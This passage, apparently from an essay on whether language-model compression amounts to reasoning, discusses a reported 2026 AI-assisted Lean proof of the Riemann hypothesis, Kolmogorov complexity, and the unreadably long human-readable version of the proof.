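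MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof doesn't refute the weaker claim that the model's weights hold a lossy record of its training text. Claude presumably learned much of its number theory from papers and textbooks, and a new proof can combine old theorems. Lean also makes imperfect memory less harmful, because it rejects any step that relies on a misremembered theorem.

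The proof also doesn't show that good compression produces reasoning. By the standard of Kolmogorov complexity, finding a proof of the hypothesis takes hardly any information, because a short program could do it by checking every possible Lean file in order of length. But that program would run for far longer than the age of the universe. The achievement was finding a proof with a practical amount of computation, and neither Kolmogorov complexity nor the loss measures how much computation is needed. Finzi and colleagues' time-limited description length comes closer to measuring this, but nobody has applied it to work like this proof.

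Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they still lack a short explanation of why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version of the proof, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages.
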